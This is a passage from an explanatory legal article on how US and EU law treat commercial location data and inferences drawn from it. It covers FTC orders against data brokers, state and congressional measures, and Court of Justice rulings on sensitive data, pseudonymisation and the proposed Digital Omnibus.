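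One could challenge this with the mosaic argument that analysing the records together is a search even if obtaining them was not. But a court would have to decide how much analysis amounts to a search. Kagan's statement that a search "does not depend on what it finds" also makes it harder to base a rule on how sensitive the conclusions are.

### Orders and laws against location brokers

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict what companies do for their own purposes. The main federal check on location brokers has been the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 it prohibited the broker X-Mode, now called Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship, and barred InMarket from selling any precise location data. It issued orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in January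 2025.

In the Gravy Analytics case, the FTC objected to the sale of location data and also accused the company of unfairly selling inferences drawn from it about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views. Under that approach, a company could break the law by selling an inference even if the buyer never saw the location data. But FTC orders apply only to the companies they name, and the Gravy order allows some uses of sensitive location data for national security and law enforcement.

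Phone companies have a separate regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of the commission's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' location data, according to Techdirt's *location data* page.

Congress has debated a general privacy law for years but has not passed one. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. A 2024 law prohibits brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to buyers controlled by foreign adversaries such as China, but it does not stop sales to American agencies.

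Some states have gone further. Montana passed a law in 2025 that restricts the government from buying personal data without a warrant or similar authority, and Maryland and Oregon have banned companies from selling precise location data.

### When a trace counts as personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and many public bodies. Police work comes under separate EU rules, and national security is largely left to member states. The GDPR applies to a trace only if it is personal data, meaning it relates to someone who can be identified. To decide whether someone can be identified, a company or court considers all the means "reasonably likely" to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained that a means is not reasonably likely if it is illegal or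 would take disproportionate effort.

Cheaper AI can therefore bring more data under the law. A location file might have counted as anonymous when identifying each person in it took days of detective work. If an agent can now identify many of them for a few dollars each, the same file may have become personal data without anyone changing it.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to publish declarations naming their spouses or partners. Readers can often infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court held that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction,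 receive the same protection.

The court later made clear that the inference need not be certain, or even correct. In a 2023 case about Meta, it said the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is accurate. In 2024 it ruled that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer might be buying them for somebody else. By that reasoning, a loyalty card's record of gluten-free bread purchases might count as health data even if the shopper bought the bread for someone else.

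This approach protects people from false inferences as well as true ones. Its weakness is breadth, since almost any detailed record of someone's shopping or movements could reveal something sensitive. Courts will need to decide how strong a clue must be for the extra protection to apply.

### Coded data and the Digital Omnibus

Companies often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that such data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. They may be personal data for the agency, which has the key, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people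 who commented. The agency still had to tell those people about likely recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The European Commission proposed going further in its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to reduce compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). If an organisation could not reasonably identify the person whom information relates to, that information would not be personal data for that organisation, even if a later recipient could identify the person.

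The member states want to keep the current definition. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they also added standards for pseudonymisation. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In December 2026 the changes were still proposals, so the current definition remained in force.

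Under the Commission's definition, a location broker could argue that it holds only coded traces and cannot name anyone, even if its customers can. That argument would be hard to defend where addresses are easy to look up, because the broker could run the same AI agent as its customers. It might succeed more easily for records such as film ratings, which contain no addresses.
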